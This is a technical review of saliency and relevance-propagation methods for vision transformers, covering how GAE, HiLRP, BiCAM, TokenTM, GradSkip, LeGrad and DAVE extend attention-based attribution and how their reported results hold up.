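Transformer Attribution makes its map by multiplying square attention maps of equal size and then reading the class token's row. This is straightforward in the original ViT because every block applies softmax attention to the same 197 tokens. Many later models are harder to handle because they combine two sequences, such as words and image regions, have no class token, or change the number of tokens partway through the network. Chefer and colleagues solved the problem of two sequences with GAE, which keeps separate relevance matrices for each sequence. HiLRP, which uses LRP rules and no attention maps, is the most general proposal so far for models that lack a class token or change the number of tokens.

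### Models without a class token

The Swin Transformer cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 56 × 56 grid of small patches. Each token attends only to tokens in the same 7 × 7 window, and alternate blocks shift the windows so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, patch merging combines each 2 × 2 group of tokens into one, reducing the grid to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, then 7 × 7. The classifier's input is the average of the 49 remaining tokens.

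A full attention map would have 3,136 rows in the first stage and 49 in the last, so the maps can't be multiplied together. There is also no class-token row to read at the end.

| Model | How its attention differs from the ViT's | Problem for the 2021 method |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | Stays within shifted windows | No single map covers all tokens |
| PVT | Shrinks the grid of keys and values first | Maps are not square |
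| MaxViT | Alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid | No single map covers all tokens |
| EfficientViT | Replaces softmax with a linear formula | The network never computes a map |

Linear attention reduces computation by changing the order of multiplication. It applies a simple function φ to the queries and keys, then computes φ(q)(φ(k)ᵀv) and divides by a normalising term. Because it multiplies keys by values first, it never forms the matrix of attention weights between tokens. A hook on the attention module would therefore have no matrix to store, although a program could compute one afterwards.

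None of the four models has a class token. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on seven transformers, but reported rollout and AttnLRP results only for the plain ViT. AttnLRP's published code has no rules for the other models' attention, and they did not want to report a generic fallback's results as AttnLRP's.

One workaround is to change the model. *TransMix* (2021), a training method that needs class-token attention, replaces Swin's last block with one that has a class token. This raised the small Swin's ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 81.6%, but a saliency map made this way explains the altered network, not the original. The original Swin's classifier averages the 49 final tokens and applies a linear layer, so each token's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. *TransMix* therefore goes too far in describing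 each patch's contribution in that model as a black box, although tracing the final tokens back to the image is difficult.

Nguyen, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Inspecting Explainability of Transformer Models with Additional Statistical Information*, tried applying GAE to Swin. Where Swin merges four patches, they averaged the four corresponding rows of the relevance matrix so that its size matched the next stage. They then summed each column of the final matrix, because average pooling weights all the final tokens equally. The resulting maps highlighted only the four corners of the image.

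Nguyen and colleagues traced this to LayerNorm. The corner tokens had unusually high variance, and GAE's product of attention maps leaves out LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation. They divided each column of the attention × gradient table by the standard deviation of its token and rescaled the table to sum to one. Overlap with the object rose from 39.06 to 49.38, and to 54.19 when they included another layer. The same changes raised it from 58.34 to 62.95 on a plain ViT. They did not test the division and the rescaling separately, so it is unclear how much each helped.

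### Cross-attention between text and image

In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. LXMERT, the question-answering model from the earlier comparison, uses it in both directions between words and image regions. Its cross-attention maps have one row per word and one column per region when the queries come from the words, and the reverse when they come from the regions.

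Chefer and colleagues keep four relevance matrices. R^tt records how much each text token depends on each text token, R^ti how much it depends on each image token, and R^ii and R^it do the same for image tokens. At the start every token contains only its own content, so

$$R^{tt} = I, \quad R^{ii} = I, \quad R^{ti} = 0, \quad R^{it} = 0 .$$

GAE then goes through the layers from first to last, using the same attention × gradient table Ā as before. A self-attention layer in the text updates two matrices:

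$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A} R^{ti} .$$

The first is the rule for a plain ViT. The second is needed because a word may already contain image content from an earlier layer, and any word that attends to it receives that content too.

When text tokens attend to image tokens, the updates are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A} R^{it} .$$

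The second update accounts for text information that returns to the text tokens through the image. If the word "ball" has influenced an image region and the class token then attends to that region, the class token also depends on "ball". For attention in the other direction, the same updates apply with t and i swapped.

The bars on R̄^tt and R̄^ii mark a normalisation. Each matrix is the sum of the identity, which stands for a token's own content, and a second part from self-attention, which the gradients usually keep small. Chefer and colleagues want both parts to count equally, so they divide each row of the second part by its sum and then add the identity back:

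$$\bar{R}_{mn} = \frac{(R - I)_{mn}}{\sum_k (R - I)_{mk}} + I_{mn} .$$

For example, suppose a single text token attends to two image regions with Ā = (0.10, 0.02). Region 1 has already drawn on region 2:

$$R^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.03 \\ 0 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{R}^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Normalisation changes the scores of regions 1 and 2 from 0.101 and 0.023 (ĀR^ii) to 0.125 and 0.115 (ĀR̄^ii). Region 2 now scores almost as high as region 1 because three quarters of what region 1 had gathered through self-attention came from region 2. The text factor multiplies both scores by the same number here, so it does not change their ratio.

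With more text tokens, the transposed text factor credits a word with image content that other words have collected, to the extent that those words drew on the first word earlier. But cross-attention moves no content from those words back to the first. Chefer and colleagues justify the factor only by saying that the tokens had already mixed, and their ablation removes the text and image factors together, so it doesn't show whether the text factor helps.

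LXMERT's class token is the first text token, so its row of R^tt scores the words and its row of R^ti scores the image regions. The earlier tests that removed image regions used 10,000 questions. In those tests, GAE beat Transformer Attribution by 1.8 points when the least relevant regions were removed first and by 1.7 points when the most relevant were removed first. Accuracy stays well above zero even with no image, because the model can often answer correctly from the question alone.

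### Finding the pixels behind a detected object

The DETR model draws a box around each object in a photograph and labels it. Its encoder applies self-attention to the image tokens. Its decoder has a separate set of tokens, called queries, each of which can detect one object. The queries attend to one another and to the encoder's output, but the image tokens never attend to the queries. GAE therefore needs only three matrices, and row j of the query-to-image matrix is the map for the object that query j detects. DETR needs no class token because each detection has its own query.

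Chefer and colleagues tested these maps on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, which show everyday scenes with hand-drawn object outlines. DETR had been trained only to draw boxes. For each detection with a class probability above 50%, they turned the map into a mask with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that best separates high scores from low ones. They compared the masks with the outlines using average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a method finds more objects and falls when it makes false matches.

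| Method (higher is better) | All reported objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Transformer Attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| GAE | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |

A mask normally counts as a match on COCO only if its overlap with the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered this limit to 0.2. Two shapes of equal size then need to share only a third of their area to match, instead of two thirds. Their reasons are that DETR's boxes are sometimes inaccurate, relevance maps are often patchy, and Otsu's method can leave holes. They left out small objects for similar reasons. They add in a footnote that with a stricter limit the older methods do only slightly better than chance, while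 GAE does two to three times better. GAE's masks are therefore better than the others but still rough.

Transformer Attribution had no rule for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using only the last cross-attention map. The gap between it and GAE therefore mostly measures the value of tracking relevance through all the layers. Removing the row normalisation lowered GAE's score from 13.1 to 11.7, and removing the self-attention factors lowered it to 11.5, both still above Transformer Attribution's 7.2. When each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it, the score fell to 0.1.

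### Four operations instead of a rule for every model

LRP can avoid many of these problems because it does not need a table of dependence between tokens, but every new kind of layer may need its own rule. Nishankar and colleagues argue in the HiLRP paper that the newer models mostly rearrange four types of operation, so four rules are enough.

| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections, pooling, patch merging | Divide relevance in proportion to contributions, with the γ-rule |
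| Bilinear mixing, a product of two activations | Queries × keys, attention × values, linear attention | Hold one factor constant and send all relevance through the other |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm, the divisor in linear attention | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads, cutting and shifting windows, joining vectors | Move relevance with the number it belongs to |

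HiLRP uses the fixed-attention rule in attention layers. The rule also covers cross-attention, where the values come from another sequence. HiLRP needed no extra matrices for CrossViT, which processes an image at two patch sizes and connects the two branches by cross-attention, and its highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of images.

The proof of conservation is short. If input j contributes z_ij to the output z_i of a linear map without a bias, exchanging the order of the sums gives

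$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i} R_i = \sum_i R_i \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}}{z_i} = \sum_i R_i .$$

Reindexing is the special case in which each output has only one input. If every step preserves the total, any sequence of them does too, so a new model built from the four operations needs no further proof. High-precision tests of the individual operations gave errors below 10⁻¹¹.

### Why patch merging is a linear map

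Swin's patch merging looks like a new operation because four tokens go in and one comes out. But the network only joins the four vectors end to end, normalises the result and multiplies it by a learned matrix W. Leaving out the normalisation and writing W as four blocks side by side, one for each patch, gives

$$y = W \begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \\ a_3 \\ a_4 \end{pmatrix} + b = W_1 a_1 + W_2 a_2 + W_3 a_3 + W_4 a_4 + b .$$

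This is an ordinary linear layer with an input vector four times as long. LRP divides the relevance among the vector's entries, and each entry's share returns to the patch it came from.

Suppose each patch holds a single number, the four contributions are 2, 2, −1 and 0, and the merged token has relevance 3. The plain rule gives the patches relevances of 2, 2, −1 and 0. HiLRP's usual setting of γ = 0.25 multiplies contributions from positive weights by 1.25. If the first two weights are positive and the third is negative, the patches receive 1.875, 1.875, −0.75 and 0, which also add up to 3.

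PVT's spatial reduction has the same form. It slides a small filter over the token grid in steps, and each output is a weighted sum of the tokens in its neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods overlap, a token's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from each. Shifting Swin's windows only changes the order of the tokens.

The unification is correct, but it means conservation requires no new rule for merging or shifting. Gradient × input already equals the plain rule on a linear map, and HiLRP handles the shifts with the ordinary backward pass. HiLRP needs explicit rules only for normalisation and GELU, attention, and linear or convolutional layers, and earlier LRP methods had covered all of these.

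HiLRP's γ-rule strengthens positive weights, whereas AttnLRP's strengthens contributions with the same sign as the neuron's sum. Many inputs are negative after a LayerNorm, and a negative input with a positive weight makes a negative contribution. HiLRP strengthens these contributions too, so its rule does not reliably emphasise positive contributions, although its description suggests that it does.

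### Maps that look right but add up to zero

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP that uses the published rules where they exist and raw gradients elsewhere. They measured the relevance that reached the pixels as a fraction of the logit, averaged over 100 images, where 1.00 means exact conservation. They also recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object.

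| Model | Relevance, naive AttnLRP | Relevance, HiLRP | Top pixel on object, naive AttnLRP | Top pixel on object, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With the naive extension, total relevance tripled on Swin and vanished on the other four models. Yet the maximum of the map still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of images. The localisation test uses only the maximum, and scores that add up to zero, such as 5, −3 and −2, can still have a clear one. A user who inspected the maps would therefore have no reason to suspect a fault.

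The zeros arise because gradient × input loses almost all relevance at a LayerNorm unless the program holds the divisor constant. The same happens with other normalisations that cancel the scale of their input. Some normalisation layers in timm, a widely used library of image models, run code that bypasses the usual patch for this rule, so the rule is not applied and no error appears. HiLRP includes a check that stops the program if any normalisation layer runs without its rule. This check may be as useful in practice as the four-part scheme, because software can cause the failure even when the right rule exists.

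HiLRP's pixel totals also fall well short of 1.00, so its pixel scores can't yet be read as shares of the logit. Even on Swin, where it does best, 23% of the logit is missing at the pixels, and on EfficientViT-B1 87% is missing. Nishankar and colleagues therefore guarantee conservation only between tokens. They describe the pixel totals as between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, although their table includes a lower value, 0.13. They attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. But the γ-rule as they print it preserves the total, and they write elsewhere that it does so for every γ, so the source of the loss is unclear.

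### Models that the four rules do not cover

The scheme does not cover MobileViT-v2, a small model that mixes convolutions with attention. Its attention block fits the four operations, but the surrounding network normalises over the whole image, so every position depends on the mean of all the others and relevance spreads across the map. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding that mean constant, which made localisation worse without improving conservation. HiLRP's top-scoring pixel fell on the object in 86% of images, and all but one of the other methods they ran on this model did so more often.

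The scheme has weaknesses even on models it covers. On EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero, so γ affects conservation as well as the look of the map. On the plain ViT-B, HiLRP found the object in 70% of images, against 78% for AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues checked a rule for deformable attention, in which the network learns where to sample the image, but have not run it on a trained detector.

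They also exclude state-space models such as Mamba, which pass information along the sequence through a running state and so, in their view, need a fifth rule. At step k the state is h_k = A_k h_{k−1} + B_k x_k, and the output is y_k = C_k h_k. The network computes A, B and C from the input. If one holds them constant and starts from an empty state, the third output is

$$y_3 = C_3 B_3 x_3 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 .$$

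This is a weighted sum of the inputs, much like the output of an attention head. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) puts these weights in matrices and applies rollout to them, with a class token at the end of the sequence, where it can draw on every patch. *MambaLRP* (2024) finds the layers that do not conserve relevance and changes their rules. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), the recurrence causes no problems once A, B and C are constant, and the obstacles include Mamba's activation function and the gate that multiplies its output. The fifth rule may therefore be little more than the fixed-attention idea applied to a recurrence, though HiLRP has not been tested on these models.

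*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) extends LRP to more architectures by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, applies these rules by following the record of operations that a deep-learning library keeps for computing gradients. That record often omits values LRP needs. For example, the library does not store the inputs to an addition because they do not affect its gradient. When values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the step until it has recovered them from elsewhere in the record.

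DynamicLRP's 47 rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, which included Mamba but not Swin, PVT or MaxViT. Even when every operation has a rule, the resulting map can still be poor. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on images with only two models, the convolutional network VGG16 and ViT-B. On ViT-B, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP with an area of 1.46 between the masking curves. It used similar settings and sent no relevance through the softmax.

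## What the 2021 map leaves out, and methods that restore it

Transformer Attribution and GAE have gaps even on the plain ViT, the model they fit best. Both set evidence against the class to zero, represent every skip connection by an identity matrix, and give one score to each 16 × 16 patch. Their gradients pass through the MLPs, but the MLPs have no term in the product of blocks. Both methods also assume that a token in a late block still represents the patch it started from.

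Later methods fill one or more of these gaps, but most of the reported gains rest only on tests by each method's own developers. Limited independent evidence supports LeGrad and leaving out early layers.

### Evidence against the class

In the earlier cat-and-dog example, patch 2 had products of −0.1 and −0.3 for "cat". GAE clipped both to 0, so the patch scored the same as a patch of blank sky. Without the clipping, it would have scored their mean, −0.2.

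Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the sign. For each block, their method BiCAM computes

$$\text{mask}^{(l)} = \sum_h \alpha_h^{(l)} \odot \left(V_h^{(l)} w_h^{(l)}\right),$$

where α_h is the class token's attention to the patches in head h, V_h holds the values, and w_h is the gradient of the class score with respect to that head's output for the class token. By the chain rule, V_h w_h is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights. BiCAM is therefore close to the class token's row of GAE's table before clipping. But it also softens the attention weights, by halving the scores that enter the softmax, and it adds up the last eight blocks where GAE multiplies all twelve.

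Su and Luo tested it by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time. They measured the area under the curve when the least important patches were zeroed first and subtracted the area when the most important were zeroed first.

| Method (higher is better) | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
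| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

Su and Luo label the second row "LRP" but cite the 2021 paper for it, so the comparison does not cover AttnLRP or other newer rules. The closest competing method is AG-CAM, an earlier method that also combines attention with gradients but produces only positive scores.

On ImageNet, BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first (0.548 against 0.530). AG-CAM does slightly better when the most important patches are removed first. One would expect signed scores to help when the least important patches go first, because clipping leaves many patches tied at zero, and the sign separates those that oppose the class from those that are irrelevant.

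However, Su and Luo never ran BiCAM with clipping, so their results do not show how much keeping the sign contributes. Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad with and without clipping. On a ViT-Large, clipping raised the score from 52.0 to 54.5 when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Both results can be right, because LeGrad clips gradients and does not multiply them by attention, but keeping negative values does not always help.

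BiCAM's settings also favour localisation over faithfulness, because Su and Luo chose the values that gave the best overlap with the object. On VOC, using all twelve blocks raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475, and softening the attention further raised it to 0.490.

The map's negative scores can mark other objects in the picture. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones, and the map for "zebra" reverses them. The negative regions had an overlap of 0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on COCO with the outlines of the other objects, while the positive regions had an overlap of 0.37 and 0.30 with the target. Gradient × input and the plain LRP rule also produce negative scores, although Su and Luo say that existing methods produce only positive ones.

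They also propose using the ratio of positive to negative relevance to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the model. The ratio rose under all three attacks they tried. But they threshold the change in the ratio from its value on the clean image, so the method requires the clean image, and someone who has that image has little need for a detector.

### The length and direction of tokens

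Representing the skip connection with an identity matrix gives a token's old state a weight of 1, whether attention adds a vector of length 50 or 0.5 to it.

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) propose a correction called TokenTM in *Token Transformation Matters*. They argue that existing methods use only attention weights and ignore the tokens that the weights multiply. This is not quite true of GAE, because the gradient of an attention weight already contains the value vector. But GAE does not account for the size of the new content relative to the old, and it has no separate term for the MLPs.

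Write E_j for a token before a layer and Ẽ_j for its transformed version, which in the attention part is the token after the value and output matrices. TokenTM multiplies column j of the attention map by

$$W_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde{E}_j \rVert}{\lVert E_j \rVert} \cdot \frac{\exp(\cos(E_j, \tilde{E}_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(E_k, \tilde{E}_k))} .$$

The left factor compares lengths. A token of length 10 whose transformed version has length 5 gets 0.5. The right factor compares directions and is larger for tokens whose direction the layer changes less. Wu and colleagues put these weights in a diagonal matrix W, then update the map as GAE does, with A·W in place of A. For each MLP, they add an update of I + W.

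The direction factor is hard to justify. It doesn't account for the class, so a layer that turns a token towards "dog" gives that token less weight than a layer that leaves its direction unchanged. The factor is also very small, averaging about 0.005, because the factors sum to one over all 197 tokens. If an MLP's output has the same length as its input, the update multiplies the token's scores by about 1.005, so the MLPs can have little effect on the map even though they are now in the formula.

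The ablation on ViT-Base fits this.

| Version | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × gradient, not combined across layers | 44.92 | 31.95 | 33.42 |
| Combined across layers | 55.25 | 16.98 | 58.34 |
| With lengths | 55.03 | 16.28 | 59.59 |
| With lengths and directions | 55.42 | 16.18 | 60.29 |

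The second row is practically GAE. Nearly all the improvement in the table comes from combining the layers, which GAE already did. Lengths and directions together add 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 points on the three measures.

Wu and colleagues compared TokenTM with GAE on DeiT. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, TokenTM scored 58.12 and GAE scored 57.53 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, TokenTM scored 74.90 and GAE scored 71.67.

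The other baselines in that comparison may be unreliable. AttCAT, an older method that multiplies gradients, token features and attention, scored 32.3 in one order of removal and 31.7 in the other. A random order gives the same curve both ways, so these scores imply that AttCAT's ranking was nearly useless. Yet Mehri and colleagues found that AttCAT outperformed all their other methods in one test, which added patches to an empty image on EVA Large. The models and tests differ, but such inconsistent results make AttCAT a weak baseline for judging a new method.

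### Unequal heads and skip connections

GradSkip estimates from the data how much of a block's relevance should go through attention and how much through the skip connection. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, use "skip" in the sense of skip connections. The method does not leave out any layers. It works backward from the last layer with

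$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l\, (\tilde{W}^l)^{\top} R^l + (1 - \beta^l)\, R^l ,$$

where W̃ is a weighted attention map whose rows sum to one and β is the share that goes through attention. To build W̃, it replaces GAE's equal average over heads with a weighted one. Half of a head's weight depends on the gradients at the tokens it attends to. The other half depends on how concentrated its attention is, measured by the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality of income.

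Buratti and colleagues tested relevance maps for a ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images. They added pixels in order of relevance, removed them in the same order, and subtracted the area under the removal curve from the area under the addition curve. With missing pixels set to the mean colour, GradSkip scored 0.45, the masking method MUTEX came second with 0.43, and Transformer Attribution scored 0.29. GradSkip needed 69 billion operations per map, and MUTEX needed about 1,000 billion.

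AttnLRP also scored only 0.29 here. In its developers' tests it scored more than twice as high as GAE, so the ranking of existing methods seems to depend a good deal on who runs them and how.

The formulas raise more serious doubts. The share β compares the gradient-weighted size of the block's output O^l with that of its input O^{l−1}:

$$\beta^l = \frac{\sum |\nabla O^l \cdot O^l|}{\sum |\nabla O^l \cdot O^l| + \sum |\nabla O^l \cdot O^{l-1}|} .$$

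When a block leaves its tokens unchanged, O^l equals O^{l−1}, so β is one half. Buratti and colleagues say that such a block should send most relevance through the skip connection, but the formula would do this only if O^l excluded the old state.

The method also starts from the gradients of the patch tokens in the last layer and discards the class token. In a standard ViT, the classifier uses only the class token, so the gradients at the last block's patch outputs are all zero and the starting formula divides zero by zero. The experiments must have used tokens from another point in the network, or a model that averages its patch tokens. Because the starting relevance uses absolute values, strong evidence against the class counts as support for it.

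The ablations concern only the heads. The score fell to 0.35 with gradients alone and to 0.33 with concentration alone. Buratti and colleagues tuned these settings on the ImageNet validation set and drew their test images from the same set. No experiment removes the rule for skip connections, which gives the method its name, so there is no separate evidence that this rule helps.

### Noise from early layers

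Mehri and colleagues, who found that early layers are often noisy, proposed a way of leaving them out that works with any attribution method. Let f_l be the part of the network from layer l onwards, x_l the tokens that enter it, and 𝒜 the method. Their technique, SkipPLUS, adds up the maps that the method gives for each later starting point:

$$\text{SkipPLUS}(x_0) = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} \mathcal{A}(f_l)(x_l), \qquad m = \lceil L/2 \rceil .$$

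Layer numbering starts at zero here, so in a twelve-layer ViT the sum covers the last six layers. A variant called PLUS starts the sum at the first layer.

SkipPLUS helped DecompX most. DecompX is a method from language processing that splits each token's vector into the parts that came from different input tokens and follows those parts forward to the logit. It gave noisy maps when started at the first layer of a ViT and much cleaner ones when started later. With SkipPLUS, it beat every other method on almost every test, across two ImageNet models and one trained on bone X-rays. GAE gained almost nothing from SkipPLUS, probably because its early layers already contribute so little.

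Other researchers' ablations support only part of this.

- Su and Luo found that adding the first four blocks to BiCAM lowered overlap with the object on VOC from 0.370 to 0.284, even though it raised faithfulness.
- Bousselham and colleagues found that LeGrad did best with few layers on a ViT-Base when the least relevant pixels went first, but improved with more layers on larger models.
- Wu and colleagues built TokenTM maps from the first layers only. Nine layers gave 50.4 in that order of removal and all twelve gave 55.4.

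So the late layers matter most, and whether the early ones do harm depends on the model and the test. The BiCAM result suggests that some of what researchers call noise is real influence from outside the object.

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) builds a clipped attention × gradient map for each layer, giving more weight to heads with larger gradients, and adds up the maps starting at layer m*. It chooses the m* that gives the best insertion or deletion score on a validation set.

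As printed, the formula uses the gradient of the loss. If this were the usual training loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in the right class, clipping would keep only the patches that oppose that class. Elsewhere the paper refers to gradients of the class logit, which the method presumably uses.

Ali, Raza and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between the total score of random groups of pixels and the change in the output when those pixels are masked. FocusViT had higher correlations than Transformer Attribution on all five datasets, ranging from 0.034 to 0.156 compared with 0.006 to 0.032. But a map with a correlation of 0.05 predicts almost nothing about the effect of masking. They did not test a version that keeps all the layers, or compare their choice of layer with the fixed midpoint of SkipPLUS, so it is unclear whether choosing the layer helped.

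### Class information in intermediate tokens

The methods of 2021 start from one number, the logit at the end of the network. LeGrad computes a class score at every layer. It averages all the tokens at layer l to get z̄^l and multiplies the average by the classifier's vector w_t, as if the network had stopped there. It then takes the gradient of this score with respect to the attention map of the same layer:

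$$s^l = w_t \cdot \bar{z}^l, \qquad E = \frac{1}{L} \sum_l \frac{1}{H(N+1)} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \left( \frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,i,\cdot}} \right)^{+} .$$

H is the number of heads and N the number of patches. The sum over i includes every row of the attention map, so a patch's score reflects its contribution to all tokens, not just the class token. The formula does not multiply layers together or require a class token.

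Bousselham and colleagues tested the two main choices on a ViT-Large trained to match images with text. The scores are for maps of the true class.

| Clips negative gradients | Uses a score from every layer | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.81 | 20.80 |
| Yes | No | 49.32 | 19.95 |
| No | Yes | 52.01 | 16.80 |
| Yes | Yes | 54.48 | 15.23 |

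The intermediate scores matter more than the clipping. On a ViT-Huge the pattern was similar but the gains were smaller.

On the ordinary ImageNet ViT-Base, LeGrad and GAE scored almost the same for the predicted class when the least relevant pixels were removed first (54.72 and 54.68). LeGrad did better when the most relevant pixels were removed first (15.20 against 17.30). Independent evidence comes from the experiment by Jo and colleagues described earlier, in which LeGrad's maps for two rival classes differed much more than Transformer Attribution's did.

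The score is the weak point because the network never applies its classifier to the tokens of layer 5, and training did not optimize those tokens to be readable by it. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, found that information useful for a task is spread over all the layers of a ViT, but they trained a new component to extract it. A layer can contain information that the model doesn't use for a given prediction, and a faithful map should include only what the model uses. Still, the masking scores suggest that LeGrad's shortcut works in practice, at least for ranking patches.

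### Pixels and grid artefacts

A map with 196 scores can't show whether the model used a dog's eye or the fur beside it, and enlarging it smoothly to 224 × 224 pixels adds no information. Taking the gradient all the way back to the pixels gives finer scores, but these often show a grid because every patch passes through the same learned matrix, whose pattern repeats every 16 pixels. Differences in how attention treats neighbouring patches add hard edges.

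Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separate the gradient into two parts. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where B is a constant bias and L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on the input, such as mixing tokens by their attention weights. The product rule then gives

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)\, X .$$

The first term is what the layer does to this input. The second is how that operation would change if the input changed slightly, and it can be large and erratic. For example, GELU multiplies an input of 1 by 0.84, but its slope there is 1.08, and the difference of 0.24 is the second term.

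DAVE drops the second term by treating attention weights, normalisation statistics and GELU's multiplier as constants. This step is not new, since it is equivalent to combining the 2022 LRP rules for attention and LayerNorm with the identity rule for GELU. Mehri and colleagues prune gradients in a similar way in *LibraGrad*.

What DAVE adds is the averaging. It rotates or shifts the image slightly, adds a little random noise, computes the pixel weights W_L, and then undoes the rotation or shift on the result. After many repetitions it averages the results and multiplies by the image:

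$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \epsilon}\!\left[\tau^{-1}\big(W_L(\tau(X + \epsilon))\big)\right] \odot X .$$

Here τ is the rotation or shift and ε is the noise. The grid is fixed to the image frame, so when DAVE moves the image and then moves the map back, the grid lands in a different place each time and blurs away. Weights on the dog's eye move with the eye, so they return to the same place and add up.

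Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE produces more stable and more precise maps than existing methods, on ViTs trained with and without labels. In their example, rotating the image by 5 degrees and shifting it 20 pixels sideways and 8 down noticeably changes the maps from AttnLRP and LeGrad, while DAVE's map still marks the same features.

A more stable map is not necessarily a more faithful one. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the grid-like components contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they look much the same for every input and explain little about any one prediction. But if a ViT is more sensitive to an edge inside a patch than to one on the border, a faithful map of that image should show it. DAVE describes the model's average behaviour on a small family of similar images. This may well be better for learning which features a model relies on, but it is less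 suitable for finding out why the model failed on a particular photograph. The averaging also takes many passes through the network, whereas GAE needs one forward and one backward pass.

### Tokens that no longer stand for their own patch

Self-attention mixes content between tokens at every layer, but the skip connections preserve each token's earlier content. In an ordinary ViT-Base, each token still seems to be linked to its own patch at the last block.

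Some large pretrained ViTs break the link completely for a few tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues described this in their 2023 paper *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. Certain tokens, mostly on plain background such as sky or wall, become far longer vectors than the rest. They keep little information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image. The network seems to reuse patches that have nothing to say as storage space. The remedy is to add registers, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch. When a model is trained with them, they take over the storage and the background tokens go back to normal. (*FocusViT* uses the name "register tokens" for the background tokens themselves, which confuses the cure with the problem.)

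Other tokens attend heavily to the background tokens because they use the information stored in them. Suppose the class token's attention weight is 0.30 for a background token and 0.02 for a patch on the dog, and the gradients for "dog" are 0.5 and 4, respectively.

| | Attention | Gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background token | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Patch on the dog | 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 |

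GAE ranks the piece of wall above the dog. The wall's score is right in one sense, since the token at that position did raise the logit. But the token's content came from elsewhere in the picture, and the relevance should go back there. The product of layers is meant to send it back, but does so only weakly. If the background token drew on the dog's patch with a score of 0.2 in an earlier block, the dog's patch gains 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, while the wall keeps its 0.15. Methods that start from the middle of the network can't trace anything that moved before their starting point. In principle, LRP carried back to the pixels doesn't have this limit.

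Bousselham and colleagues saw these spots in raw attention and GAE. When they asked for the basket in one photograph, GAE marked it only faintly among bright patches of background. LeGrad leaves out the attention weight, so in the example above it would compare 0.5 with 4 and rank the dog first.

On OpenImages, a collection of varied everyday photographs, the localisation scores for a ViT-Base trained with text were 48.4 for LeGrad, 5.9 for GAE and 0.9 for raw attention. Part of the gap comes from how the test turns maps into outlines. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps everything above 0.5, so one extremely bright background token can push the whole object below the threshold. LeGrad and GAE were much closer on the masking test, which uses only the order of the pixels (14.0 and 17.7 respectively, where lower is better).

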